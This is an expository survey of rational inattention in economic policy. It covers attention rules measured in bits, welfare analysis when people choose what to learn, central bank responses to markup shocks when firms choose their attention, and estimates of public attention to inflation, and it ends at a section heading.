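# Optimal Economic Policy When People Choose What to Learn

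## Given information and acquired information

Rational inattention is the theory that people choose what and how much to learn by weighing better decisions against the effort of learning. This matters for economic policy because most policy analysis treats people's knowledge as fixed. A government that plans to soften swings in heating bills may account for many households misjudging their bills, but it will usually assume that they misjudge them to the same degree under every policy. This assumption fails if households decide how closely to follow their bills. The policy changes how useful it is for households to know their bills, so they learn more or less than before, and their knowledge then differs from what the government measured.

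Economists distinguish given (exogenous) information, whose accuracy does not change with policy, from acquired (endogenous) information, whose accuracy people choose. The choice between these assumptions can reverse a conclusion about optimal policy. In a model of monetary policy, *Exogenous Information, Endogenous Information and Optimal Monetary Policy* (Paciello and Wiederholt, 2011) finds that one response to a certain kind of shock is never optimal when the attention of price-setting firms is fixed but always optimal when the firms choose it.

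The theory goes back to Christopher Sims, a macroeconomist who wanted to explain why people react so slowly to economic news. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, in the sense engineers use for a telephone line. Much later work replaces this fixed limit with a deduction from people's payoff for each unit of attention they use.

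### Signals, precision and bits

Consider a household that heats with gas. The wholesale price of gas differs from its usual level by x, which is normally distributed with mean zero and variance s². A household that knew x would cut its gas use by a·x, where a depends on how much of the wholesale price reaches its bill. But the household has only a signal, which is x plus noise. The noise may come from a half-remembered news item or a partly read bill. The precision of the signal is one divided by the variance of the noise.

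A sensible household scales down a noisy signal. Its best estimate of x is the signal multiplied by the response weight, s²/(s² + n), where n is the variance of the noise. Across many households the noise averages out, and average gas use falls by the product of a, the response weight and x. Inattention therefore makes the average response smaller than it would be under full knowledge, and it makes households that face the same price behave differently from one another.

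To put a price on attention one needs a unit for it, and the usual unit comes from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, entropy is minus the sum of p·log₂(p), which gives one bit for a fair coin and two bits for four equally likely outcomes. Mutual information is the expected fall in entropy that a signal brings. For a normal variable the entropy is ½·log₂(2πe·variance), so the constants cancel and the mutual information between x and the signal is

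k = ½·log₂(variance of x before the signal / variance of x after the signal).

Each bit of attention cuts the remaining variance to a quarter, so k bits reduce an initial variance of s² to s²·2^(−2k). The response weight equals the share of the variance that the signal removes, 1 − 2^(−2k).

*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) gives the main justification for assuming that attention has a fixed cost per bit. If information is available in every possible form and people choose the most efficient one, mutual information is proportional to the expected number of symbols they have to take in. If time or effort rises in proportion to that number, the cost of attention is proportional to the number of bits. The assumption of normally distributed noise is also justified when the shock is normal and losses are quadratic, because a signal with such noise is then the best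 one a person could design.

The unit has its limits. Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, pointed out that a drug company's clinical trial and a step outside to see whether it is raining both yield one bit, provided each answer had even odds beforehand. Nobody would expect them to cost the same. The theory fits information that lies about unread, such as a gas tariff, much better than information that someone first has to produce. (Where the options are few and separate, as with insurance plans, it yields choice probabilities in place of a response weight.)

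### The attention rule

Suppose that a misjudgement of size e costs the household (w/2)·e² and that each bit of attention costs m. With k bits of attention, the expected cost of mistakes is (w/2)·a²·s²·2^(−2k). The household chooses k, which cannot be negative, to minimise

(w/2)·a²·s²·2^(−2k) + m·k.

A little more attention lowers the expected cost of mistakes at the rate w·a²·s²·ln 2·2^(−2k) and raises the cost of attention at the rate m. Attention is at its best level where these rates are equal, which gives 2^(2k) = w·a²·s²·ln 2/m, and so

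k = ½·log₂(R), where R = w·a²·s²·ln 2/m,

if R exceeds one, and k = 0 otherwise. R is the marginal benefit of attention when the household pays none, divided by its marginal cost. If even the first sliver of attention is not worth its price, the household does not look at all. Paciello and Wiederholt derive this rule for managers who set prices. Maćkowiak and colleagues write the same rule as a response weight, which in the present notation is 1 − 1/R.

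When R is 16, the household uses 2 bits of attention, its response weight is 15/16, and its average response is 0.94a. If the government absorbs half of every movement in the wholesale price, the household's best response is only a/2. Because R is proportional to the square of the best response, R falls to 4 and attention to 1 bit. The response weight drops to 3/4 and the average response to 0.375a. An analyst who assumed that attention stays at 2 bits would have predicted 0.47a. If the government absorbs three quarters of each movement, R falls to 1 and attention falls to zero.

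| Best response | R | Attention chosen | Average response | Average response if attention stays at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 16 | 2 bits | 0.94a | 0.94a |
| a/2 | 4 | 1 bit | 0.375a | 0.47a |
| a/4 | 1 | none | 0 | 0.23a |

The mistakes differ more than the average responses do. The mean squared mistake is a²·s²·2^(−2k). Under the attention rule, this equals m/(w·ln 2) whenever the household pays any attention, so it does not depend on a. If attention were fixed at 2 bits, halving a would cut the mean squared mistake to a quarter. When the household chooses its attention, it responds to a lower a by learning less, and its mistakes stay the same size. A policy that lowers the stakes to reduce errors may therefore fail to reduce them unless the stakes fall so low that the household stops paying attention.

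These numbers assume that attention is measured in bits. A different cost function would change the size of the effect but not its direction. If the cost of attention rose in proportion to the precision of the signal, as Angeletos and Sastry (2024) assume in one example in *Inattentive Economies*, halving a would reduce the average response from the same 0.94a to 0.44a, and attention would end only once a had fallen to a sixteenth of its original value. The choice between cost functions is still open. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, note that much of the literature has used mutual information largely because it is tractable, and that people in perception experiments often respond less to incentives than it predicts. The figures in the table are therefore best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

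### Two planning problems

Welfare is W(g, k) when the policy is g and people pay attention k. Under given information, a planner picks g to maximise W(g, k₀), where k₀ is a fixed level of attention estimated from data. Under acquired information, the planner picks g to maximise W(g, k(g)), where k(g) is the attention people choose when the policy is g. The function k(g) constrains the planner, much as a demand curve constrains a government that sets a tax.

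Paciello and Wiederholt set up two problems in which the central bank has the same objective and the economy has the same households, firms and shocks. With given information, the variances of the noise are "structural parameters" that do not depend on monetary policy. With acquired information, firms choose these variances by solving their own attention problem, and the central bank takes this into account when it chooses its rule.

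Holding information fixed can mean fixing the variance of the noise, as given information does here, or fixing the number of bits. The two are equivalent in the table because the variance of the gas price stays the same. But suppose the government calms the wholesale market and cuts s² to a quarter of its value, leaving a unchanged. The response weight then falls from 0.94 to 0.79 if the noise variance is fixed, stays at 0.94 if the number of bits is fixed, and falls to 0.75 if households choose their attention. Luo and Young (2014), in *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention*, found that fixing the variance of the noise and fixing the capacity for attention (or its marginal cost) lead to different policy implications.

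The gap between the two planning problems is an instance of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy need not hold under another, because people adapt their behaviour to the policy. The usual remedy is to give the people in a model rational expectations, so that they understand the new policy. But such a model can still contain a noise variance that was estimated once and then held fixed. In the gas example, an analyst would measure a precision of 15/s² before the reform and 3/s² after the government absorbs half of each price movement. If the theory is right, the reform changes this precision but not the cost of mistakes w or the cost of attention m. Sims counted this as an advantage over models that just assume measurement error, since the theory predicts the form of the errors from the problem that people are trying to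 solve.

The evidence that Maćkowiak and colleagues collect mostly supports the idea that attention moves with incentives. Managers in New Zealand had more accurate views of the economy when they expected to change their prices soon or faced more competitors. Brazilian professional forecasters could update their inflation forecasts on any day, but more of them did so, and more accurately, on the day of a monthly contest. However, investors log in to their accounts less often after the market has fallen, which looks more like a wish to avoid bad news than a judgment about whether the information is worth the effort. For people who behave this way, k(g) still depends on policy, but the attention rule would give it the wrong shape.

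### The private and the social value of attention

It might seem that a planner has to value every change in attention that a policy causes. The envelope argument removes much of this work. Split welfare into people's own payoffs V(g, k), net of their attention costs, and the externalities E(g, k), which are the effects on others that people do not take into account. With subscripts for derivatives, a small change in policy alters welfare by

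V_g + E_g + (V_k + E_k)·k′(g).

People choose their attention so that V_k is zero. A small change in attention therefore leaves their own payoff unchanged and affects welfare mainly through its effects on others, so the attention term reduces to E_k·k′(g). Where people pay no attention at all, V_k may be negative, but then a small change in policy usually leaves attention at zero.

For the household with R equal to 16, a small increase in attention barely changes its own payoff. If it raised its attention from 2 bits to 2.1, its expected cost of mistakes would fall by 0.093m and its attention cost would rise by 0.1m, a net loss of less than 0.007m. Its mean squared mistake would fall by 13 percent, a noticeable improvement for anyone else who suffers from those mistakes.

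The argument holds only for small changes. When the government absorbs half of each price movement, the household's combined cost of mistakes and attention falls from 2.72m to 1.72m. If attention were fixed at 2 bits, the cost would fall only to 2.18m. An analysis that assumes given information therefore misses almost half of the household's gain from a reform of this size, even if the household's attention affects nobody else.

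The envelope argument also requires the planner to count attention costs as real losses. This is part of constrained efficiency, the best outcome available to a planner who cannot pass information between people and must respect their attention costs. Angeletos and Sastry use such a planner, who may regulate what people consume and how they pay attention, and may even replace prices with other messages, but people still bear the cost of taking those messages in. By this standard, a household is not inefficient merely because it responds by 0.94a or ignores the gas price altogether.

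Angeletos and Sastry contrast their approach with work by Emmanuel Farhi and Xavier Gabaix, who compare market outcomes with those of fully attentive people and look for taxes that close the gap. At the household's chosen level of attention, more information reduces the loss from mistakes at a rate of m per bit. A planner who ignores attention costs will count this as pure gain and want people to pay more attention, even where they have done the best they can for themselves.

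In a small exchange economy, Angeletos and Sastry show that each person pays attention up to the point where its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost, and that the planner's condition is almost the same but also includes the effect of one person's attention on the payoffs of others. Other people's behaviour may also change the cost of attention, unless that cost satisfies a condition called invariance.

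From a planner's point of view, people may make poor use of the information they have, or collect too much or too little of it. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, provide the benchmark for efficient use, in which people act on their information as a planner would want them to. They show that under strategic complementarity, where a person gains more from an action when others take more of it, people respond more strongly to public information because it also helps them predict what others will do. This stronger response raises the volatility of the whole economy. It is too strong if society gains less from such coordination than the individuals do.

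People can use information efficiently without acquiring it efficiently, as Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014) explain in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*. A variant of the gas example gives one simple reason. Suppose each misjudgement causes the operator of the gas network the same loss as the household, (w/2)·e². For any signal the household might have, the gas use that minimises its own expected loss also minimises the operator's, so use is efficient. But a planner would count both losses and replace w with 2w in the attention rule. R would then be 32 and attention 2.5 bits, whereas the household chooses 2 bits.

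It can be difficult to correct how people acquire information without disturbing how they use it, because most policy instruments affect both. A tax or subsidy that changes *a* alters both how strongly people respond to what they know and how closely they look. The problem is harder in financial markets. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) shows that, outside special cases, no policy based only on prices and individual trade volumes can make both trading and information acquisition efficient.

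## The central bank's response to markup shocks

When many firms raise their prices at once, a central bank must decide how strongly to resist. The usual advice depends on why prices are rising. Paciello and Wiederholt (2014) show that it should also depend on whether firms' attention is fixed or chosen.

### Two shocks and one objective

The model economy has many firms, each selling its own variety of good, and a representative household that buys all of them. Each firm sets a price and then supplies whatever the household orders at that price. The household knows the full state of the economy, but the managers who set prices see only noisy signals of it, and the noise differs from firm to firm. The central bank controls the money supply, and the household spends all its money on goods. Money therefore equals the price level p plus consumption c, with all three measured as percentage deviations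 from their normal levels. If the bank keeps money constant, a rise in prices lowers consumption one for one.

Two kinds of shock disturb this economy. A technology shock changes how much firms can produce with a given amount of labour. A markup shock changes the desired markup, which is the percentage by which a firm would like its price to exceed its marginal cost. It does so because customers become more or less willing to switch between varieties. A fully informed firm would set its price at

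p + φc·c + φλ·λ − φa·z,

where λ is the deviation of the desired markup from its usual value and z is the deviation of productivity. The coefficient φc is positive because higher consumption takes more labour and so raises costs.

If every firm were fully informed, all would charge the same price, so the terms after p would sum to zero and consumption would be (φa/φc)·z − (φλ/φc)·λ. The household wants consumption to respond to technology, because consuming more is worthwhile when labour is more productive. It does not want consumption to respond to markup shocks, because then firms raise their prices and consumption falls even though the economy's capacity to produce is unchanged. Under perfect information, technology shocks therefore cause efficient fluctuations and markup shocks cause inefficient ones.

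The central bank wants to maximise the household's expected utility. Paciello and Wiederholt show that, up to a quadratic approximation, this means minimising the expected value of

(c − c*)² + δ·(variance of prices across firms),

where c* is the efficient level of consumption. Price dispersion is wasteful because the household buys too much of the varieties that happen to be cheap and too little of the others, although all of them cost the same to make. The weight δ is larger when customers switch easily between varieties. The bank acts under commitment, which means that it announces its rule in advance and keeps to it even when departing from it later would pay.

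The government also pays a production subsidy that offsets the average markup, so the bank has to deal only with fluctuations around that average. Paciello and Wiederholt assume that the government cannot adjust the subsidy each quarter as the markup changes, because Congress has to approve fiscal policy in the United States. Later work on taxes shows that this assumption matters a lot.

### The best policy under given information

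Earlier work had answered the question while taking people's information as given. Ball, Mankiw and Reis (2005), in *Monetary Policy for Inattentive Economies*, let firms update their information with a fixed probability each period. Adam (2007), in *Optimal Monetary Policy with Imperfect Common Knowledge*, gave price setters a fixed amount of attention. Both found that the central bank should stabilise prices completely after a shock that causes efficient fluctuations (technology in the first paper, labour supply in the second), but not after a markup shock.

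In the technology case, the bank raises the money supply by (φa/φc)·z, so a firm's ideal price no longer depends on productivity. Managers then have no reason to react to their noisy signals about productivity. Prices stay the same, and consumption rises by exactly the efficient amount. The same policy is optimal under acquired information, and the only difference is that managers stop following productivity altogether.

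For markup shocks, suppose that the bank changes the money supply by g0·λ, so that a negative g0 means tightening when the desired markup rises. Let r be the variance of the noise in managers' signals divided by the variance of λ. If markup shocks do not persist, the price level and consumption are

p = [(φc·g0 + φλ)/(φc + r)]·λ and c = [(r·g0 − φλ)/(φc + r)]·λ.

Each firm's price also differs from the average by the noise in its own signal, multiplied by the same coefficient as in the equation for p. Tightening shrinks this coefficient, so prices rise less and differ less across firms. But it also makes the fall in consumption larger. With r fixed, the bank can reduce one inefficiency only by increasing the other, and the best compromise is

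g0 = (1 − δφc)·φλ/(r + δφc²).

After a positive markup shock, the bank tightens if δφc is greater than one, which means that price dispersion is harmful enough. Otherwise it loosens to protect consumption. It never stabilises prices completely, which would require g0 = −φλ/φc. Just short of this value, so little dispersion remains that removing the rest would bring almost no benefit, while further tightening would still reduce consumption. The price level therefore always rises somewhat at the optimum.

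This is also the textbook result for economies in which prices are sticky for other reasons. Paciello and Wiederholt compare their fixed-precision model with the Calvo model, in which firms are fully informed but only a random share can change prices each quarter. When markup shocks are persistent, the optimal responses in the two models are almost the same, so replacing sticky prices with a fixed amount of inattention gives little reason to change the policy advice.

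### What changes when firms choose their attention

Managers now choose the precision of their signals, at a cost of m per bit. Under the attention rule, they attend to λ only if the benefit-to-cost ratio R exceeds one. Here R = w·a²·s²·ln 2/m, where s² is the variance of λ, w is the cost of pricing mistakes, and a is the response of a firm's ideal price to λ. Monetary policy affects a. If the bank tightens when the desired markup rises, the ideal price moves less, so managers gain less from learning about the markup.

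Let B be the value of R when the bank does nothing and no other firm reacts to the markup, so that B = w·φλ²·s²·ln 2/m. If B is at most one, and φc is at least one half, managers ignore the markup anyway. The shock then does no harm and the bank should leave it alone. If B is greater than one, the optimal policy is

g0 = −(φλ/φc)·(1 − 1/√B).

At this point, managers stop paying attention to the markup, so prices do not respond to it and there is no price dispersion. The bank only has to cancel enough of the shock's effect on the ideal price that the remainder is not worth a manager's time, whereas under given information it would have to cancel the whole effect.

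The reason the trade-off disappears is easiest to see when φc equals one, because a firm's ideal price then depends on money and the markup but not on what other firms charge. Here a is g0 + φλ, and each unit of money that the bank withdraws lowers a by one unit. The price level responds by a·(1 − 1/R). If managers kept the same response weight, prices would fall by only 1 − 1/R units for each unit of money withdrawn, so consumption would suffer. But managers also look less closely, which lowers prices by another 2/R units. Prices therefore fall by 1 + 1/R units in total, more than the money withdrawn, so the household's spending power improves and consumption falls less after the shock than it would have without the tightening.

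Paciello and Wiederholt prove that this extra effect dominates for all parameter values. As long as managers pay some attention to the markup, the bank can reduce both price dispersion and swings in consumption by tightening more. Once managers stop paying attention to it, further tightening only lowers consumption, so the bank should go no further.

The result depends partly on the cost function for attention. If the cost rose in proportion to precision, as in the alternative version of the gas example, and φc equalled one, prices would fall by exactly as much as the money supply. Consumption would stay the same while dispersion fell, so the bank would still tighten until managers stopped watching the markup. But if the first small amount of attention had almost no cost, managers would keep watching the markup until the bank had cancelled its entire effect on their ideal price, and the earlier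 argument against full cancellation would apply again. Complete stabilisation therefore requires even the first small amount of attention to have a non-negligible cost. Mutual information has this property, but some other plausible cost functions do not, so the result is less secure than the proofs alone suggest.

Policy can work through attention in other settings too. In *Monetary Policy, Endogenous Inattention, and the Volatility Trade-off*, by Branch, Carlson and colleagues, people choose how often to acquire information. A less active monetary policy directly makes output more volatile, but it also anchors expectations, which makes output less volatile.

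### An illustration

The following numerical example uses the formulas and benchmark parameters of Paciello and Wiederholt. The parameters include an average markup of 25 percent, equivalent to a price elasticity of demand of five, and give φc = 0.857, φλ = 0.0571 and δ = 5.83. The value B = 4 is an additional assumption. With the markup variance that Paciello and Wiederholt use, it corresponds to a ratio m/w of about 0.00012. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt had found in a larger model that ratios between 0.0001 and 0.0002 match how prices respond to shocks in the data, so the assumption is at least not extreme.

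If the bank does nothing, other firms' price increases raise R from 4 to 5.1, and managers choose 1.18 bits of attention. When the desired markup rises by a tenth, from 25 to 27.5 percent, prices rise by 0.52 percent on average and consumption falls by the same amount. The table shows the effects of tightening. Losses are in thousandths of the variance of λ, and the last column holds precision at the level firms choose when the bank does nothing.

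| Money response g0 | Attention | Consumption response | Loss | Loss if precision stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 bits | −0.052 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| −0.010 | 0.92 bits | −0.049 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.020 | 0.61 bits | −0.045 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| −0.033 | none | −0.033 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| −0.050 | none | −0.050 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

At the optimum, g0 = −0.033, the bank withdraws money, yet consumption falls by less than it does when the bank is passive. A small first step away from passive policy, however, reduces the loss slightly less than it would if precision were fixed, because managers who pay less attention make larger mistakes about the markup. These mistakes offset part of the gain from lower stakes.

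Suppose a central bank measures precision while it is not responding to markup shocks, then treats that precision as fixed. It finds r = 0.24 and uses the formula for given information to set g0 = −0.050. It expects managers to keep paying attention to the markup, consumption to respond by −0.063 and the loss to fall to 4.2. But managers stop paying attention once g0 reaches −0.033, and tightening beyond that point only lowers consumption. The loss is 2.5, which is lower than the bank expected but more than twice what it could have achieved.

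This problem is a form of the Lucas critique, and better data would not solve it. If the bank measured again, it would find that firms now have no information about the markup, so r would be infinite and the same formula would give g0 = 0. Once the bank was passive, managers would go back to using 1.18 bits. The formula and the measured precision agree at only one policy, about −0.030, where managers use 0.19 bits and the loss is again about 2.5. At that policy, the bank has measured everything correctly and chosen the best response to the precision it observes, but a little more tightening would eliminate the remaining attention and more than half of the loss.

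The loss is equivalent to about 0.21 percent of the household's consumption per period under the passive policy and 0.04 percent under the optimal policy. Paciello and Wiederholt estimate that the gain from responding optimally to shocks, compared with not responding, is about a third of a percent of consumption for ratios m/w between 0.0001 and 0.0004. They do not count the further benefit that managers who don't need to follow the whole economy can focus on conditions at their own firm.

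Under the optimal policy, easier access to information about markup shocks lowers the household's welfare, or leaves it unchanged if firms ignore the shocks anyway. When attention takes some effort, but not enough for firms to ignore the shocks on their own, making it easier forces the bank to tighten more to discourage it. If attention took no effort, every firm would know λ and consumption would respond by −0.067 whatever the bank did, for a loss of 4.4.

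The optimal policy also depends on commitment. Once managers are ignoring the markup and prices no longer respond to it, the bank would do better to leave the money supply alone, because withdrawing money then only reduces consumption. But if managers expected this, they would have reason to pay attention to the markup again. They can safely ignore it only if they trust the bank to tighten as promised. In the Calvo model, commitment matters instead because firms need to trust the bank not to exploit them while they cannot change their prices.

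### When one firm's attention encourages another's

When φc is below one, prices are strategic complements, meaning that a firm's ideal price rises when other firms charge more. Attention is then complementary too. When other managers follow the markup, the price level moves with it, so each manager gains more from following it. When φc is below one half, this feedback is strong enough that the same policy allows several equilibria.

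When φc = ¼, the policy that makes a manager barely willing to ignore the markup if everyone else does also has an equilibrium in which everyone devotes 1.58 bits of attention to it. The bank cannot be sure which equilibrium will occur. Paciello and Wiederholt assume that it wants to rule out this uncertainty and chooses the best policy with a unique equilibrium, which requires some extra tightening. With B equal to 4, the bank has to cancel about 57 percent of the shock's direct effect on the ideal price, whereas 50 percent would be enough if it could count on the equilibrium without attention. Prices are again completely stable, but the extra tightening reduces consumption somewhat.

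### Variations on the model

The exact formulas hold for markup shocks that last one period. For persistent shocks, Paciello and Wiederholt solved the model numerically with values of m/w from 0.00001 to 1, and complete price stabilisation was optimal in every case they tried. The contrast with given information, under which complete stabilisation was never optimal, also held.

The kind of inefficiency the shock causes matters more. The proof covers any shock to which consumption would respond too strongly, or in the wrong direction, if firms were fully informed. It does not cover shocks to which consumption would respond too weakly, and the paper leaves open whether complete stabilisation is optimal for those. The gap is understandable, because discouraging attention is an obvious remedy for an excessive response but not for an insufficient one.

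The optimal policy is the same if managers can follow the price level, output or any other combination of the two shocks instead of receiving separate signals about each. They then choose to track their own ideal price, and the bank's response to technology shocks already keeps productivity from affecting that price. The bank can also set an interest rate instead of the money supply, because either instrument can bring about the same set of equilibria. However, interest rate rules make multiple equilibria more likely, and the bank may have to let the rate react to prices or output to exclude them.

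With monetary transaction frictions, complete stabilisation is optimal only if the cost of attention is high enough. If households must hold cash for one period before they can spend it, movements in expected prices and consumption affect labour supply and costs. The threshold for m/w is 0.00009 for one-period markup shocks and lower for persistent ones. Values of 0.0001 to 0.0002 fit the price data, so complete stabilisation remains optimal, though only by a small margin for one-period shocks.

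The most demanding assumption is that the central bank observes the markup. Paciello and Wiederholt relax it by supposing that the bank instead knows output, the efficient level of output and the price level. The bank can then tighten slightly less than is optimal, so that managers still devote a tiny amount of attention to the markup. The price level moves a little with the markup as a result, and the bank can infer the markup from it with an arbitrarily small welfare loss. This works only if the bank can measure tiny price movements exactly. With ordinary measurement error, it would have to let prices move enough to detect, and Paciello and Wiederholt leave the case of noisy indicators to later research.

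A central bank may also have limited attention. In *Rationally Inattentive Monetary Policy*, Bernstein and Kamdar study a policymaker who must divide attention between demand and supply shocks, so observing one more precisely means observing the other less precisely. People may in turn infer unobserved shocks from the bank's interest rate decisions. In *The Informational Effect of Monetary Policy and the Case for Policy Commitment*, Jia (2022) finds that the best rule then responds only gradually to cost-push shocks, which include markup shocks.

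### Firms that learn from their own sales

In all these variations, firms learn by paying attention to the state of the economy. But a firm can also learn from its own sales, which it observes with almost no effort. Benhima and Blengini (2019) model this kind of learning in *Optimal Monetary Policy When Information Is Market-Generated*, and their advice for efficient shocks is nearly the opposite.

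The main example is a shock that makes people more willing to work. It lowers costs, and output should rise. If people's information is taken as given, a central bank with a noisy signal of the shock would increase the money supply. The extra spending would raise output while prices stayed fairly stable, because firms do not foresee it when they set their prices.

A firm that observes its own demand can at least partly detect surprise spending, because demand for its product depends on total spending and on competitors' prices. When demand rises, the firm attributes the rise to spending as far as its beliefs about costs allow, and adjusts its price accordingly. The central bank can therefore no longer use surprise spending to manage output, but it can still influence how much firms learn about costs. After the labour supply shock, firms with good private information cut their prices, which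 lowers demand for other firms' products. A fall in demand is thus a sign that costs have fallen. If the bank reduces the money supply at the same time, demand falls further and the sign becomes clearer. Firms then set more accurate prices, and the price level moves more.

Benhima and Blengini show that the best policy makes demand as informative as possible. The bank should respond more strongly when random swings in spending obscure the signal, and less strongly when its own information is poor. If firms pay limited attention to the bank's announcements, this policy fully substitutes for them, and firms set the same prices as they would if they had heard the announcements perfectly.

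The best policy depends on how well firms observe their demand. In a simulation where all underlying shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best policy still magnifies price movements when the noise in observed demand has a standard deviation of 0.2. When the noise rises to 0.5, the best policy stabilises prices instead. Benhima and Blengini call it an open question whether real firms observe their demand clearly enough to justify magnifying price movements. In a dynamic version of the model, prices also affect spending through the real interest rate. This can reverse the direction of the bank's response, but the bank still aims to make demand informative.

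The contrast with Paciello and Wiederholt comes mainly from what the central bank knows. A perfectly informed bank can bring about the efficient response to a technology shock on its own, so firms do not need to know about the shock. In Benhima and Blengini, the bank has only a noisy signal, and firms' private information usefully adds to it. However, firms in their model face no attention costs. If they did, a policy that relies on attentive firms would impose those costs, while price stability would avoid them. Benhima and Blengini point to this trade-off but do not solve it.

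There is no such disagreement for markup shocks. Benhima and Blengini find that the central bank should respond to these shocks by making demand as uninformative as possible. When the desired markup rises, prices rise, which increases the demand each firm faces at its own price. The bank tightens policy to hide the markup increase from firms.

### Firms that also decide what to produce

In the models so far, firms use noisy information only to set prices, and they produce whatever customers order. In *Optimal Monetary Policy with Informational Frictions* (Angeletos and La’O, 2020), firms must also choose some inputs, such as capital or materials, before they know the state of the economy. Inattention then affects what the economy produces even if prices are fully flexible.

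Suppose one firm is optimistic about the economy and another is pessimistic. Since both have real information, it is efficient for the optimistic firm to produce more, but customers will buy more from it only if it charges less than the other firm. Neither firm knows the other's beliefs when it sets its price, so each firm's price has to fall as its own optimism rises. Most firms are optimistic in a boom, so the price level should fall. A central bank that kept prices stable would prevent relative prices from shifting demand towards the more optimistic firms. Angeletos and La'O call the policy of letting the price level fall in booms "leaning against the wind", and they show that price stability becomes optimal again if firms use noisy information only to set prices.

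Angeletos and La'O's second departure from Paciello and Wiederholt concerns taxes. The government in their model cannot levy a lump-sum tax, but its other taxes are flexible enough that monetary policy never has to substitute for a missing tax. A subsidy on sales removes the monopoly distortion, and with standard preferences the remaining taxes need not vary with the business cycle. Monetary policy then reproduces the flexible-price outcome. They find that this combination gives firms the right incentives both to use information and to collect it, so the policy from their main analysis, which takes information as given, does not change when firms can acquire it.

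By this standard, the central bank in Paciello and Wiederholt is correcting a distortion that the tax system should correct. If the production subsidy could follow the desired markup, markup shocks would no longer distort consumption and the bank would not need to discourage attention to them. In the illustration, the remaining loss of 1.1 arises because the subsidy is fixed. The bank's policy keeps firms from acquiring or using information that is privately valuable and socially harmful, but the instrument it uses also lowers consumption. Where fiscal policy is slow to adjust, this policy may still be the best available.

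Efficient use of information does not guarantee efficient acquisition, as the gas network example showed, but Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2020), in *Learning over the Business Cycle*, explain when one policy can secure both. Using information and collecting it both determine how closely a firm's actions follow the underlying state of the economy. If taxes and monetary policy align the private and social gains from following that state, and the cost of information depends only on how actions and the state are related, then firms collect the right amount of information and use it efficiently. There are two exceptions. The cost may depend on other people's behaviour, for instance when firms track prices instead of the underlying shocks. People may also be unable to insure one another, so that mistakes create inequality that no individual takes into account. The network operator's losses in the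 gas example are a similar external cost of mistakes.

Angeletos and colleagues also let firms learn from prices and output, which creates another externality. A firm that responds strongly to what it knows makes prices and output more informative for others, but gains nothing from doing so. The government should encourage such behaviour with taxes that fall in booms, and the bank should tighten policy more in booms than it otherwise would. In their numerical examples, each percentage point of additional output calls for taxes up to a quarter of a point lower and interest rates up to a quarter of a point higher. If taxes cannot vary with output, the bank has to correct the externality as well, and its policy may become either tighter or looser in booms, depending on whether firms learn mostly from prices or from output.

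All of this applies to efficient fluctuations. For markup shocks that taxes cannot offset, Angeletos and colleagues expect the opposite, that the policymaker would try to minimise what people can learn from prices and output. To follow this advice, a central bank would have to know which kind of shock it faced, which is hard to tell from the data. In the United States, the usual measure of technology shocks is almost unrelated to output, employment, prices and interest rates over the business cycle, and economists still disagree about how much of the cycle is efficient.

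## Inflation policy and the public's attention to inflation

The advice on markup shocks assumes that firms change how much attention they pay when policy changes. Economists can't observe attention directly, so they infer it from surveys of inflation expectations. They either measure how much people revise their expectations after inflation surprises them, or give people a published figure and check whether it changes their expectations.

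### How expectations respond to surprises

Suppose that people expected inflation of 3 percent and it turns out to be 5 percent. Fully attentive people revise their beliefs by the whole two points. Others revise them by only a fraction, which is the response weight from the gas example. Pfäuti (2021), in *Inflation – Who Cares?*, estimates it from the equation

new expectation = constant + ρ·(old expectation) + ρ·γ·(inflation − old expectation),

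where ρ is the persistence that people attribute to inflation and γ is the response weight. Under the attention rule, γ should equal 1 − 1/R. Here R = 2ρ²σ²/λ, where σ² is people's uncertainty about inflation before they receive a signal and λ is the cost of information relative to the stakes. The level of inflation does not appear in this formula. If inflation were always exactly 10 percent, people could forecast it perfectly without ever checking.

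Pfäuti finds that the response weight for American consumers' average expectation was 0.75 before 1990 and 0.31 afterwards. Professional forecasters' weight fell from 0.70 to 0.41. For 2010 to 2020, the estimates for the two groups range from 0.04 to 0.17. Attention was higher in decades when inflation was more volatile and persistent, as the formula predicts. In the formula, the fall from 0.75 to 0.31 corresponds to a fall in R from 4 to 1.45, which would require ρσ to fall by about 40 percent.

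A later paper, *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (Pfäuti, 2023), allows the coefficients to differ above and below some rate of inflation and estimates that rate from the data.

| Expectations | Threshold | γ below it | γ above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers, average, 1978–2024 | 3.91% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Consumers, median, 1978–2024 | 4.44% | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Consumers, quarterly data, 1960–2023 | 3.21% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
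| Professional forecasters, since 1981 | 3.92% | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Pfäuti's 2025 revision still finds that attention doubles when inflation exceeds about 4 percent. The exact threshold is less certain, since it moves by more than a percentage point depending on the data used. It is also unclear whether attention jumps at a threshold. Pfäuti finds that a single threshold fits the data better than a gradual increase, and that attention does not rise further once inflation passes it. Korenok, Munro and Chen measure attention by Google searches and find a threshold of 3.55 percent for the United States, but searches keep rising with inflation above that level.

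The increase in attention is smaller than the formula implies. Above the threshold, the standard deviation of inflation rises from 2.04 to 3.21 percent and perceived persistence from 0.78 to 0.85. If people's uncertainty rose in proportion to volatility and λ stayed the same, γ would rise from 0.18 to about 0.7. Either uncertainty rises less than volatility, or people respond less to incentives than the formula implies, as they do in perception experiments.

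Attention also appears to affect inflation. Pfäuti finds that after news of a cut in oil supply, inflation rises by about 0.4 percentage points if attention is high and 0.2 points if it is low. Across four American regions, inflation also rises more after such news when people search for "inflation" more, even after controlling for regional inflation. This suggests that the difference doesn't simply reflect other things that change when inflation is high, such as how often firms reset their prices. Pfäuti estimates that oil news added 2.7 points to American inflation between April 2021 and mid-2022, and would have added only 1.5 points if attention had stayed low.

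### Information experiments

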